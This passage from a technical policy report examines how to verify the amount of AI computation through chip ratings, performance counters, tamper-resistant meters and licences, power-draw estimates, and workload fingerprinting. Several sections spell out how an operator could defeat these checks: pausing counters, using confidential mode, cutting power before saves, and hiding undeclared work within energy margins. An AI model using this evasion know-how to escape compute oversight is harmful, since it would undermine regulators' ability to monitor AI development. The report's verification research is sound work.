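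"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total across all the chips involved. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or five racks of 72 B200s would exceed this. The threshold equals about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, less than a hundredth of the 10^20 FLOP/s that President Biden's 2023 order set for reporting a cluster. Even at peak speed, a cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold would need about five months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule's text mentions both training and running advanced models, and BIS seems to have chosen a level that covers substantial use of them as well as frontier training.

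### What a peak rating leaves open

A chip's rated speed sets an upper limit on how much it can compute. In 30 days, 758 H100s can do at most 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. If a company claimed to have trained a 10^25 FLOP model on those chips in a month, an inspector could reject the claim without visiting the data centre. But the limit is the same even if the chips sat idle all month, so it can't confirm that a run was small.

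The rating also doesn't show what the chips are connected to. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed of a link the chip could have, whether or not a cable is plugged in. The November rule adds up TPP across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as sites networked to operate as a single pool. To tell whether data centers are linked, an exporter needs more than a list of chips. It has to know how the operator has set up its network and which customers share it.

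The hardware also reveals little about its purpose. The new rule exempts computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products, services or content to users, but GPUs have the same TPP whether a data centre uses them to recommend videos or to train a language model. The evidence for the exemption is an online report. For other uses, BIS relies on the data centre to vet its customers and on the exporter to obtain those checks. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

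Use can also change after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed may need a new authorisation if the operator starts providing their capacity to restricted companies, even though the chips themselves have not changed. Ansari argues more broadly that export controls assume someone can verify how buyers use chips and stop them from pooling weaker ones, but provide no way to do either.

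### Would more specialised chips reveal their use?

Chip designers have begun to build separate hardware for two phases of inference, processing the prompt and writing the answer. The model can process all of a prompt's tokens together. For a 10,000-token prompt, the 100-billion-weight model above needs about a second of arithmetic on the same chip, but still only 15 milliseconds to read its weights. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends most of that phase waiting for memory. A chip for prompts therefore needs fast arithmetic and can use cheap memory, while a chip for writing answers mainly needs fast memory.

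Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for the prompt phase, in September 2025. Nvidia listed its speed as 30,000 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits and its memory as 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. Its TPP would be between 60,000 and 120,000, depending on how much of the advertised speed comes from sparsity, so it would count under export law as one of the most powerful chips in the world.

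Finding a building full of these chips would be fairly weak evidence of inference, because processing a long prompt is nearly the same computation as the forward pass in training, and the backward pass consists of more large matrix multiplications. Memory would be a bigger obstacle to training. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weights and the records used to update them. That is 1,600 gigabytes for this model, which would take 13 of these chips to hold, whereas the weights fit on one chip for inference at 4 bits. Training would also require the chips to exchange results quickly. These are serious obstacles, but DeepSeek's work on the H800 suggests that a determined developer can reduce some of them.

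A chip designed only to write answers would be stronger evidence, since it has little arithmetic capacity for its price and training models on it would be expensive. Such a chip might not be identifiable under current export limits, though, because the January rule measures the bandwidth of DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory outside the processor die. Groq's inference chips keep a model's weights in memory on the die, so a very fast chip of this type could have almost no DRAM bandwidth.

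Proving that a chip can only run models would not rule out its use in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write many answers, scores them, and uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Inference chips can generate the answers while GPUs elsewhere adjust the weights. A chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits could never train that model, but it could produce millions of examples for training another.

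## Can a chip count its own operations?

Data-centre AI chips already contain circuits that count parts of their own activity, and operators routinely read these counters to find machines that are idle or running badly. If the operator is honest and knows which number formats the chips used, the readings give a reasonable estimate of how many operations the chips performed. They are a weaker basis for checking a legal threshold, because the chip's owner controls the counters and the law excludes some of the chip's activity.

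### How a performance counter works

A performance counter is a small register connected to some part of the chip. Some counters go up by one whenever an event happens, such as a program executing an instruction. Others go up on every clock tick during which a particular circuit is busy. Software reads the register twice and subtracts to get the count for the time between readings. Suppose a chip runs at 1.83 billion ticks per second and the counter on its matrix units rises by 915 million in one second. The matrix units were busy for half the ticks, so their activity was 50%.

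Nvidia's tool for doing this across a data centre is DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager). By default it takes one reading per second, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, and an operator can raise this to as many as ten. The readings cover activity in the matrix units (Nvidia calls this "tensor activity"), activity in the general-purpose cores at 64-, 32- and 16-bit precision, memory traffic, and data sent between chips.

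Each reading is an average over the interval and doesn't identify the program or instruction responsible. A reading of 20% tensor activity could mean that a fifth of the matrix units ran for the whole interval, or that all of them ran for a fifth of it. The number of operations is the same in both cases, so averaging barely affects a count, but it removes detail that might help show what the chip was doing. Some counters share circuitry, so the tool has to alternate between them and estimate what it missed. On the T4, an older Nvidia chip, DCGM can read tensor and 32-bit activity at the same time, but not 16-bit activity as well.

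*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, through Nvidia's management library. A program takes two samples at least 100 milliseconds apart, and the library calculates the average activity between them. The counters run continuously, so short bursts of work still show up. But the library doesn't release the raw counter values, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation.

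Reading averages barely slows a chip, but *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown from comprehensive profiling at 2 to 10 times. The paper's own system profiles only an occasional kernel, a small program that the GPU runs as one job, with an estimated average slowdown of 0.045%. The researchers ran 154 applications on 32 GPUs and simulated a deployment of 100,000. The system shows that a chip maker could collect counter data from a huge number of chips. It would need changes before a regulator could use it, because it merges readings from volunteers so that nobody can trace them to a particular user, and a regulator needs one company's total.

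### "GPU utilisation" measures something else

"GPU utilisation", the best-known measure of how busy a chip is, gives almost no indication of how many operations the chip performed. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the cluster-management tool Omnia, defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels were executing, so time spent running even a tiny kernel counts.

The H100 has 132 processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with four matrix units. If a program kept one SM busy all day with ordinary arithmetic, GPU utilisation would be 100% and tensor activity would be zero. SM activity, which is averaged over all the processors, would be 0.8%. SM activity can also mislead, because Nvidia counts a processor as active if it has been assigned at least one group of threads, even if those threads are only waiting for data from memory. A chip generating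 an answer for a single user spends most of its time waiting in this way, so GPU utilisation and SM activity can both be high while the matrix units do very little.

### From activity to operations

To convert matrix-unit activity into operations, a monitor multiplies three numbers for each number format and adds up the results:

operations = activity × peak rate for the format × time

An H100 doing 16-bit work at 50% activity performs 0.5 × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600, or about 1.8 × 10^18, FLOP in one hour. At that rate, reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws would take about 56 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 100,000 H100s. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 5.6 million chip-hours.

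The published peak rate assumes that the chip runs at its top clock speed, but a chip under heavy load often runs slower, so the formula can overestimate the rate of operations. In an example from Nvidia's manual, a test program ran 16-bit matrix multiplications on an A100, and DCGM showed tensor activity of about 93%. The formula gives 0.93 × 312, or 290 teraFLOP/s, but the test program measured only 253. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference. A reduced clock speed would account for it, since activity is a share of clock ticks and a slower clock produces fewer ticks per second.

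*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) handles this by combining tensor activity with the measured clock speed. The H100's matrix units can do about 541,000 FLOP per tick at 16 bits, so a monitor can multiply that figure by the number of busy ticks to estimate the total. If the clock averaged 1.6 billion ticks per second instead of 1.83 billion, the hour of work above would come to 1.56 × 10^18 FLOP, about 13% less.

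The paper describes its measure as independent of the number format, because it gives the chip's work as a share of the peak, whatever that peak is. This suits an operator who is looking for inefficient jobs. A regulator needs the total, and the total depends on the format:

| H100 at 50% activity for one hour | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All 16-bit | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| Busy time split equally between 16-bit and 8-bit | 2.7 × 10^18 |
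| All 8-bit | 3.6 × 10^18 |

Someone who knows the activity but not the number format can therefore estimate the operation count only to within a factor of two. Four million chip-hours at 50% activity could mean 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, or 1.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The uncertainty is greater on newer chips such as Rubin, whose 4-bit rate is almost nine times its 16-bit rate.

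A monitor could reduce this uncertainty by counting instructions of each type. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small, low-power computers, used this approach to check its own estimates on a desktop GPU. It took the counts from Nvidia's developer profiler and added up the additions, the multiplications and twice the multiply-adds. For matrix instructions, it multiplied the count by 2,048, the number of multiply-adds in a 16 × 8 × 16 instruction. A fixed factor would not work on Hopper, where instructions of the same type can differ 32-fold in size.

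Choosing the right counter can be confusing too. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user quotes the profiler's descriptions of a "Tensor" pipeline and a "Tensor Core" pipeline. According to these descriptions, the two pipelines are different, and each executes its own set of instructions. A monitor that read only one could miss most of the chip's arithmetic.

AMD's chips have similar instruments. Omnia collects the routine readings through AMD's ROCm SMI software. AMD also documents counters on its MI200 data-centre chips that record matrix operations separately for each number format, in units of 512. Counters like these would remove most of the factor-of-two problem for an honest operator.

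### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, obtains figures for operations without counting what the chip's circuits did. For Google's TPUs, it takes the figure from logs in which Google's XLA compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, has recorded the operations for each step. For GPUs, it calculates the figure from a description of the model, including its number of weights and layers.

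These are model FLOP, the operations the neural network mathematically requires. The estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per training token also counts model FLOP. Hardware FLOP are the operations the chip performs, including repeated or wasted work, and a counter on the matrix units measures these. Engineers often divide a run's model FLOP per second by the chips' peak rate to get its model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. *CCL-Bench 1.0* always uses the 16-bit peak for this, so a job that ran in 8 bits would appear twice as efficient as it was.

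The two totals can differ substantially, and the legal total can differ from both.

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard many of them and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them adds an extra forward pass, which raises the computation from 6 to 8 FLOP per weight per token. A perfect meter would then record 1.2 × 10^25 hardware FLOP for a run of 9 × 10^24 model FLOP. The European Commission excludes calculations repeated to save memory, so this run would be below its threshold even though the meter reading was above it.

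**Padding.** Hopper's largest matrix instruction handles 64 rows at a time. A batch of 65 tokens is therefore padded with zeros to 128 rows, and nearly half of the arithmetic is on those zeros. The waste is small in training, where batches are large, and is about 1.5% with 4,097 tokens.

When a machine crashes during training, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. The meter counts that work twice. It also counts the failed experiments that the Commission leaves out.

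**Sparsity.** A regulator would have to specify whether a company should report the operations that a sparse instruction skips.

Suppose a company's chips perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The company may have trained two unrelated models with 7 × 10^24 FLOP each, and neither reaches the EU threshold. Or it may have trained one base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then used another 3 × 10^24 on each of two specialised versions. The base model's compute counts toward both versions, so each has a cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The meters would show the same total in both cases.

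A verifier could tell these cases apart only with records of which job each chip was running, and for which model. The meter reading would still help check those records, since the operations in the declared jobs should add up to roughly the metered total. A later section covers how a verifier might test the records.

### Who controls the counters

Since 2019, Nvidia's Linux drivers have by default let only administrators read the GPU's performance counters. Nvidia's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, named after the error message other users see, explains how an administrator can grant them access. The restriction helps a cloud provider monitoring its tenants, but it doesn't constrain a company that owns its chips, because that company is its own administrator.

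An administrator can also stop the readings with a single command, which makes DCGM return blank values for every GPU it manages on that machine. Administrators have an ordinary reason to do this, because DCGM can conflict with the developer profiler and Nvidia advises pausing one to use the other. An inspector who found gaps in a company's logs therefore could not assume that the company was hiding something.

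The full version of Nvidia's confidential-computing mode turns off the counters because someone watching them could infer what a customer's program was doing, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The mode is available on Hopper and Blackwell chips and protects a customer's data and code from the company that runs the machine. ACM Queue reports that the chip enforces the shutoff in hardware. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but makes the counters available, and the chip's attestation report, a signed statement about its own state, shows when that mode is on.

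This is an obstacle to using today's counters for regulation. Customers can switch off the cloud provider's best measure of how much computation they run by choosing a standard privacy feature, which the provider can hardly treat as suspicious. Requiring everyone to use developer mode would bring back the leak Nvidia was trying to close. A purpose-built meter might avoid the conflict by releasing only a daily or monthly total, which would reveal far less to an eavesdropper than a reading every tenth of a second.

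### Meters that the owner can't reset

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a device, called a secure meter. It would count mostly what a performance counter does, including arithmetic operations, use of the matrix units and data sent off the chip. Users can directly control and reset today's counters, whereas a secure meter would reset only under agreed conditions, such as the renewal of a licence. The chip would sign the reading with a private key so that a verifier could tell which chip it came from.

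The meter would have to keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory can do this, but it is slow to write and wears out, so the chip can't save every change. If it saved the total once an hour, an owner could cut the power just before each save and keep nearly an hour of work out of the count. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the latest value when power fails. They also mention rounding the total up each time the chip starts. If the chip added the most work it could have done since the last save, its owner would gain nothing by cutting the power.

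Counter overflow is a smaller problem. A meter that counted every FLOP would overflow a 64-bit register in about five hours on an H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate. The designer would need to use a wider register or count in larger units.

### Licences that run out

A meter can also limit use. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, which expires after a set amount of computation rather than on a set date. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can fetch the licence and load it by hand. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, sells licences that unlock extra functions on chips that customers already own.

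The cheapest design would reuse circuits already on the chip. RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance noted that the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. As Ansari summarises it, the report suggests adding logic that compares these counts with a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest of the metering designs against someone trying to cheat, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging.

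*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by James Petrie, proposes a simpler meter that counts clock cycles. A regulator signs a licence file containing a number of cycles, one chip's identity and a serial number. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and adds the cycles to its allowance. This prevents an owner from forging a licence, using it twice or copying it to another chip. Petrie thinks a firmware update could add the system within about a year to existing chips that have certain common security features.

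Clock cycles are easier to track than operations and harder to tamper with, but they measure time. A licence for 10^16 cycles would run an H100 at full speed for about two months. In that time the chip could do up to 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP at 16 bits, twice that at 8 bits, or none at all. The licence therefore caps the work, much as the chip's peak rating does, but doesn't show how much the owner did. An owner could also save up licences and use them all at once on many chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a tamper-resistant clock so that unused licences would expire.

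A firmware lock is also a single point of failure. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove it by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block does some simple but essential job, such as directing data left or right, and has its own usage allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
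2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases the allowance.
4. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

This design needs no permanent memory for the count, because switching the chip off erases the remaining allowance, which hurts only the owner. The design also keeps no secret key on the chip for an attacker to steal. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

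The circuits would be small. Petrie estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Issuing the licences could be a bigger burden. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day.

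Petrie's blocks would be better at stopping unauthorised use than at measuring compute. The operations they count may be data transfers or additions in one part of the chip, so converting an allowance into FLOP would require assumptions about the workload. Ansari also points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single sealed boundary around them. Petrie's main adversary is a well-funded private group trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips in secret, and he treats a government with physical access to the chips as a harder case.

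Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip compute meter in the literature he reviewed, and he classes the whole category as "requires R&D". He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a similar range for any security hardware that manufacturers build into the chip. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started now, the transition would be complete sometime between 2030 and 2034.

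The proposals have also met with scepticism. The blogger struct (2024) compares them to digital rights management, the software locks on films and games, and notes that such controls are not always easy to enforce on ordinary hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about the long run, but expect that states could get around on-chip verification until substantial further research is done.

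Ansari recommends starting with the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers are cooperative, and developing a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure for cases that need more assurance. Using the existing counters seems practical now for a regulator that mainly wants to catch mistakes. The regulator could ask a provider for each job's tensor activity, clock speed and number format, and compare them with what the developer declared. It would still need other evidence for jobs in confidential mode and for companies that run their own chips.

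## Can the amount of computation be estimated from power draw?

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a verifier who doesn't trust the operator can put a meter on the power cable instead of relying on the chip's own counters. In the most relevant experiment so far, estimates of computation from power draw were typically about 10% off for honest training jobs. Power is a much weaker check on an operator who wants to cheat, because the operator chooses the number format, clock speed and data, and each of these changes how much energy an operation uses.

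### From joules to operations

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch uses a little energy, which rises with the square of the supply voltage. The chip also draws some power when it is doing nothing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the total as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws without doing any work. Suppose an A100 draws 350 watts, of which 80 are overhead, and each operation takes 1.5 picojoules (a picojoule, or pJ, is 10^-12 joules). The other 270 watts then pay for 1.8 × 10^14 operations per second. The meter shows only the 350 watts, so the verifier has to get r and P₀ some other way.

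### An experiment on two V100s

In 2026 a researcher tried this on a machine with two V100s, the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The estimate came from an energy balance:

FLOP = (net energy − memory energy − interconnect energy − overhead energy) / energy per FLOP

Net energy is what the two chips used during a job, minus what they would have used while idle. Memory energy is the amount of data moved to and from memory, multiplied by a fixed amount of energy per terabyte. Interconnect energy is calculated the same way for data sent between the two chips. Overhead energy is a fixed number of watts multiplied by the length of the job. The researcher set the fixed values and the energy per FLOP by fitting them to jobs whose FLOP counts were already known.

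Suppose a job lasts 250 seconds and uses 100,000 joules more than idling would. If memory traffic accounts for 10,000 joules, the interconnect for 2,000 and overhead for 10,000, the remaining 78,000 joules went to arithmetic. At 3 pJ per FLOP, the job performed 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

The jobs trained small language models in 16-bit arithmetic on randomly generated tokens. The researcher tried 91 configurations, varying settings such as model width, model depth and batch size, and kept the 88 in which both chips were busy at least 80% of the time. Each configuration ran ten times. PyTorch, the software that ran the models, calculated the true FLOP count from the matrix sizes. The aim was to estimate model FLOP, but power reflects hardware FLOP, which includes recomputation, so the estimate would be too high for a run with a lot of it.

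The researcher then calibrated the formula on a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 different splits.

| Readings used | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory traffic and interconnect traffic | 15.1% |
| Power and memory traffic | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| All three, with a small neural network | 10.4% |

The formula was more accurate without the traffic readings. This may be because the memory reading measured only how often the memory interface was active, so the researcher had to infer the amount of data from the chip's maximum bandwidth. The result is encouraging for verification because a power meter is much easier to install than equipment that measures traffic inside a server.

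An earlier experiment by the same researcher used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small Nvidia GPU that draws at most 25 watts. Across 21 configurations in 32-bit arithmetic, the mean error was 4.5%, but 59% of the test splits included at least one job whose estimate was off by more than 10%.

On the V100s, deliberate disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst case under-reported the computation by 41%.

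### How far the result carries

A median error of 10% is well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers in their own estimates, but with the three-reading formula many jobs were off by more than 20%. A frontier training run is a single job that keeps much the same configuration for weeks or months, so if the formula is 25% off for that configuration, measuring for longer won't correct the error.

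The V100 experiment was also easier than a real inspection. All the jobs used one number format, whereas a Rubin chip can switch between 16, 8 and 4 bits. The experiment used only two chips, while a frontier run needs thousands that exchange data over several kinds of network. The calibration jobs closely resembled the test jobs, but a verifier might not have such good examples of what a developer was running.

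The power readings came from the V100s' own sensors, so the experiment did not test an outside meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used an outside sensor, a current probe clamped to the supply of an Nvidia H200, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The probe picked up changes in current but not voltage or steady current, so it couldn't measure energy. Kimpson used it to check what kind of work the chip was doing, which the next section covers.

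Some evidence suggests that power and computation are closely related on newer chips too. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) predicts the power draw of H100 servers during training from the FLOP they perform, with an average error of 11.5%. Assuming that the servers draw their rated maximum gives errors of 27–37%. A verifier would have to reverse this model, because it estimates power from a known number of operations.

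### Why energy per FLOP varies

**Chip generation.** Dividing a chip's rated power by its peak speed gives a rough estimate of its energy per FLOP at full load. The table takes speeds from *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), and the rated power of the H100 and B200 from *The 1/W Law* (2026).

| Chip | Rated power, watts | Dense 16-bit rate, teraFLOP/s | pJ per FLOP |
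|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 125 | 2.4 |
| H100 | 700 | 989 | 0.71 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 0.44 |

A formula calibrated on a V100 would therefore badly underestimate the work done by a B200. But newer chips aren't always more efficient. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), a consumer Blackwell chip did less matrix multiplication per watt than the older Hopper data-centre chip in most tests.

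**Number format.** Kimpson and colleagues measured the other influences on energy use by running the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of format, data and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for 8-bit integers that were all zero to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers chosen to use as much energy as possible. Changing only the format made a 13.5-fold difference. Part of that difference comes from the type of circuit, because the 32-bit operations ran on the general-purpose cores and the rest ran on matrix units.

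The same calculation can take different amounts of energy. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found that large 32-bit matrix multiplications on a GB200, a Blackwell system, were about 40% more energy-efficient when the matrix units emulated them with 16-bit arithmetic. The chip drew more power this way but finished in less than half the time.

**Data.** The values being multiplied affect how many transistors switch. If a circuit receives 0101 and then 1010, all four bits flip, but none flip if it receives 0000 twice. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that this is why random numbers take more power to multiply. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power on random values than on fixed ones and ran about 4% slower,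 so it used roughly 74% more energy per FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues found a 1.88-fold range from data alone. Values resembling those in a real neural network were near the top of that range, so data should cause much less error on ordinary jobs than the full range suggests.

Data can also affect speed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that one kind of matrix multiplication on a B300 took 31.1 milliseconds with random weights and 18.9 milliseconds with all-zero weights. This was a single run without power or clock readings, so the cause is uncertain.

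**Clock speed.** A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which makes each operation use more energy. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the A100's clock, so they assumed that the voltage could vary by 10% either way. Since energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage, the highest value is (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5, times the lowest.

A power meter becomes less informative once a chip reaches its power limit and slows its clock. In a separate test of B300s at their limit, changing the matrix shapes lowered the clock from 1,174 to 960 megahertz and the throughput from 1,366 to 1,163 teraFLOP/s. A power meter would have shown about the same reading in both cases.

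### How much work could a meter miss?

Kimpson and colleagues use these ranges to calculate how much computation a prover could hide from a verifier with a perfect power meter. In their main case, the prover declares 16-bit work on an A100, and the verifier has confirmed that the work ran in that format. Such work can take from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. The verifier must accept the higher figure, since an honest prover might have needed that much. A cheating prover could run the declared work at the lower figure and use the remaining energy for undeclared computation.

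If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the difference is about 143 watts, and uncertainty about the overhead adds another 41, for a total of 184 watts. In the experiments, the hidden work that used the least energy per operation was 8-bit multiplication by zeros, at 0.51 pJ. At that rate, 184 watts is enough for 3.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which is 1.16 times the chip's peak 16-bit rate. The remaining 58% of the chip's time is just enough to perform these operations, because the A100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

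The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit. It assumes that one job can reach every favourable extreme at once, including multiplying by zeros, which does no useful work. If the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, as training probably would, the limit falls to 0.66. The researchers also ran real pairs of jobs that used about the same energy, and the cheating job hid up to 0.41 of the chip's 16-bit capacity. If ten thousand A100s each did this for a month, they would hide about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's training threshold.

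A verifier with more information could reduce the limit considerably:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Hidden work, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Only the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much as real 8-bit language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip already in use | 0.059 |

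Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The last figure would be good enough for many purposes, but it depends on knowing the prover's clock speed, and no deployed method lets an outsider check that. If the clock speed is unknown, rerunning the work leaves the limit at around 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They took their energy readings from the A100's own counter, and an outside meter would add further errors.

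These limits are consistent with the 10% error on the V100s, because honest developers tend to use similar formats, realistic data and sensible clock speeds, which keeps their energy per FLOP in a fairly narrow range. A cheating prover can vary energy per FLOP across the full range.

### From the chip to the building

A verifier could meter each chip, server or rack, or the whole building. Baker and colleagues point out that a building may need only a few standard electricity meters, but the reading would include power used by other processors, network equipment and cooling, which the verifier would have to estimate and subtract. Metering each chip avoids the need for this estimate but could require redesigning the servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

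A building's meter is most useful for showing that a site is too small for a large training run. At 0.44 pJ per FLOP, 10^26 FLOP takes at least 4.4 × 10^13 joules, or about 12 gigawatt-hours. Finishing in a month requires an average of 17 megawatts, before allowing for cooling or chips running below their peak speed. A site that drew one megawatt all month almost certainly did not complete such a run. The verifier should leave a wide margin, because 8-bit arithmetic roughly halves the energy per operation and future chips will need less.

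Computation is much harder to estimate from the power draw of a large site. *The 1/W Law* lists an H100's idle power as 300 watts, so a reading of 30 megawatts could come from 100,000 idle chips that are computing nothing. The same reading could come from about 43,000 chips running at full power with the rest switched off. Those chips could perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, which would pass California's threshold.

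Server meters would narrow this down by showing which machines were active and for how long. Baker and colleagues propose a form of compute accounting that compares active chip-hours with the number the declared jobs should have needed. Suppose a developer declares a 10^25 FLOP run on H100s and the verifier expects it to reach 50% of peak speed, which means 5.6 million chip-hours, as in the previous section. If the meters show 8 million, the extra 2.4 million could have been used for over 4 × 10^24 undeclared FLOP, or the declared run may have reached only 35% of peak speed. The verifier needs independent evidence about the declared job to distinguish these cases.

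Larger sites also give a prover more ways to cheat. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their limit to a whole facility, partly because the prover can choose how to divide declared work among the chips. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could also check reported power use against the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat.

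### Where calibration data could come from

Better estimates would require power readings from large jobs on current chips, along with an accurate record of what each job did. AI companies have the chips but probably wouldn't publish the records. Independent researchers can keep good records but have few chips. A 2026 proposal for a public observatory would use publicly funded clusters, which could provide both the chips and the records. These clusters would publish their chips' power, clock speed, temperature and other telemetry, with a label for each job, and could add outside measurements later.

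The proposal suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips that is used to develop the open language model Apertus. The model's weights and training data are public, so outside researchers could work out its training FLOP and compare the result with the power readings.

According to the proposal, a voluntary scheme would mostly attract operators nobody suspects of cheating. Companies might also join to avoid stricter checks. These problems are serious for enforcement but matter less for calibration, which mainly needs accurate records. Ordinary training jobs would still cover only a small part of the range that Kimpson and colleagues found. To help a verifier facing a dishonest operator, the clusters would also have to run test jobs with unusual formats, data and clock speeds, and measure their power draw with outside meters.

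## Can monitoring tell training from inference?

On ordinary workloads, a monitor can tell training from inference about 98% of the time by tracking second-to-second changes in a chip's power, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari reached this accuracy in June 2026 with readings that Nvidia's recent GPUs already provide. Enforcing a limit on training is harder because a 3% false-alarm rate means thousands of false alarms in a large data centre, accuracy falls when an operator disguises its training, and some newer training methods consist largely of inference.

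### Where the traces differ

Training and inference send the matrix units the same instructions, so the useful differences are in what happens around the multiplications.

During training, power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. In each step, the chips draw high power while they run the forward and backward passes, then less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published measurements in which a step takes roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds, computing fills 55–80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Inference software that serves users constantly adds and removes requests, so its power fluctuates without a regular cycle. The training cycle comes mostly from many chips waiting for one another. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, training made the power rise and fall by only a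 few watts.

Each training step ends with a weight update, which inference does not have, and this update can be detected even on one chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and found that the update was the most recognisable part of training. The current dips briefly during the update because the chip is moving numbers through memory and doing little arithmetic.

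Memory use differs too. With the common training method described in the section on chip ratings, which needs 16 bytes per weight, training a model of 7 billion weights takes about 112 gigabytes, while running it at 16 bits per weight takes 14. But a server with many users also stores intermediate results for each conversation, and these can fill the rest of the memory, so the amount in use is weak evidence by itself. Changes in memory use over time are more informative, and Rahman and Tajdari's monitor tracks how quickly it levels off after a job starts.

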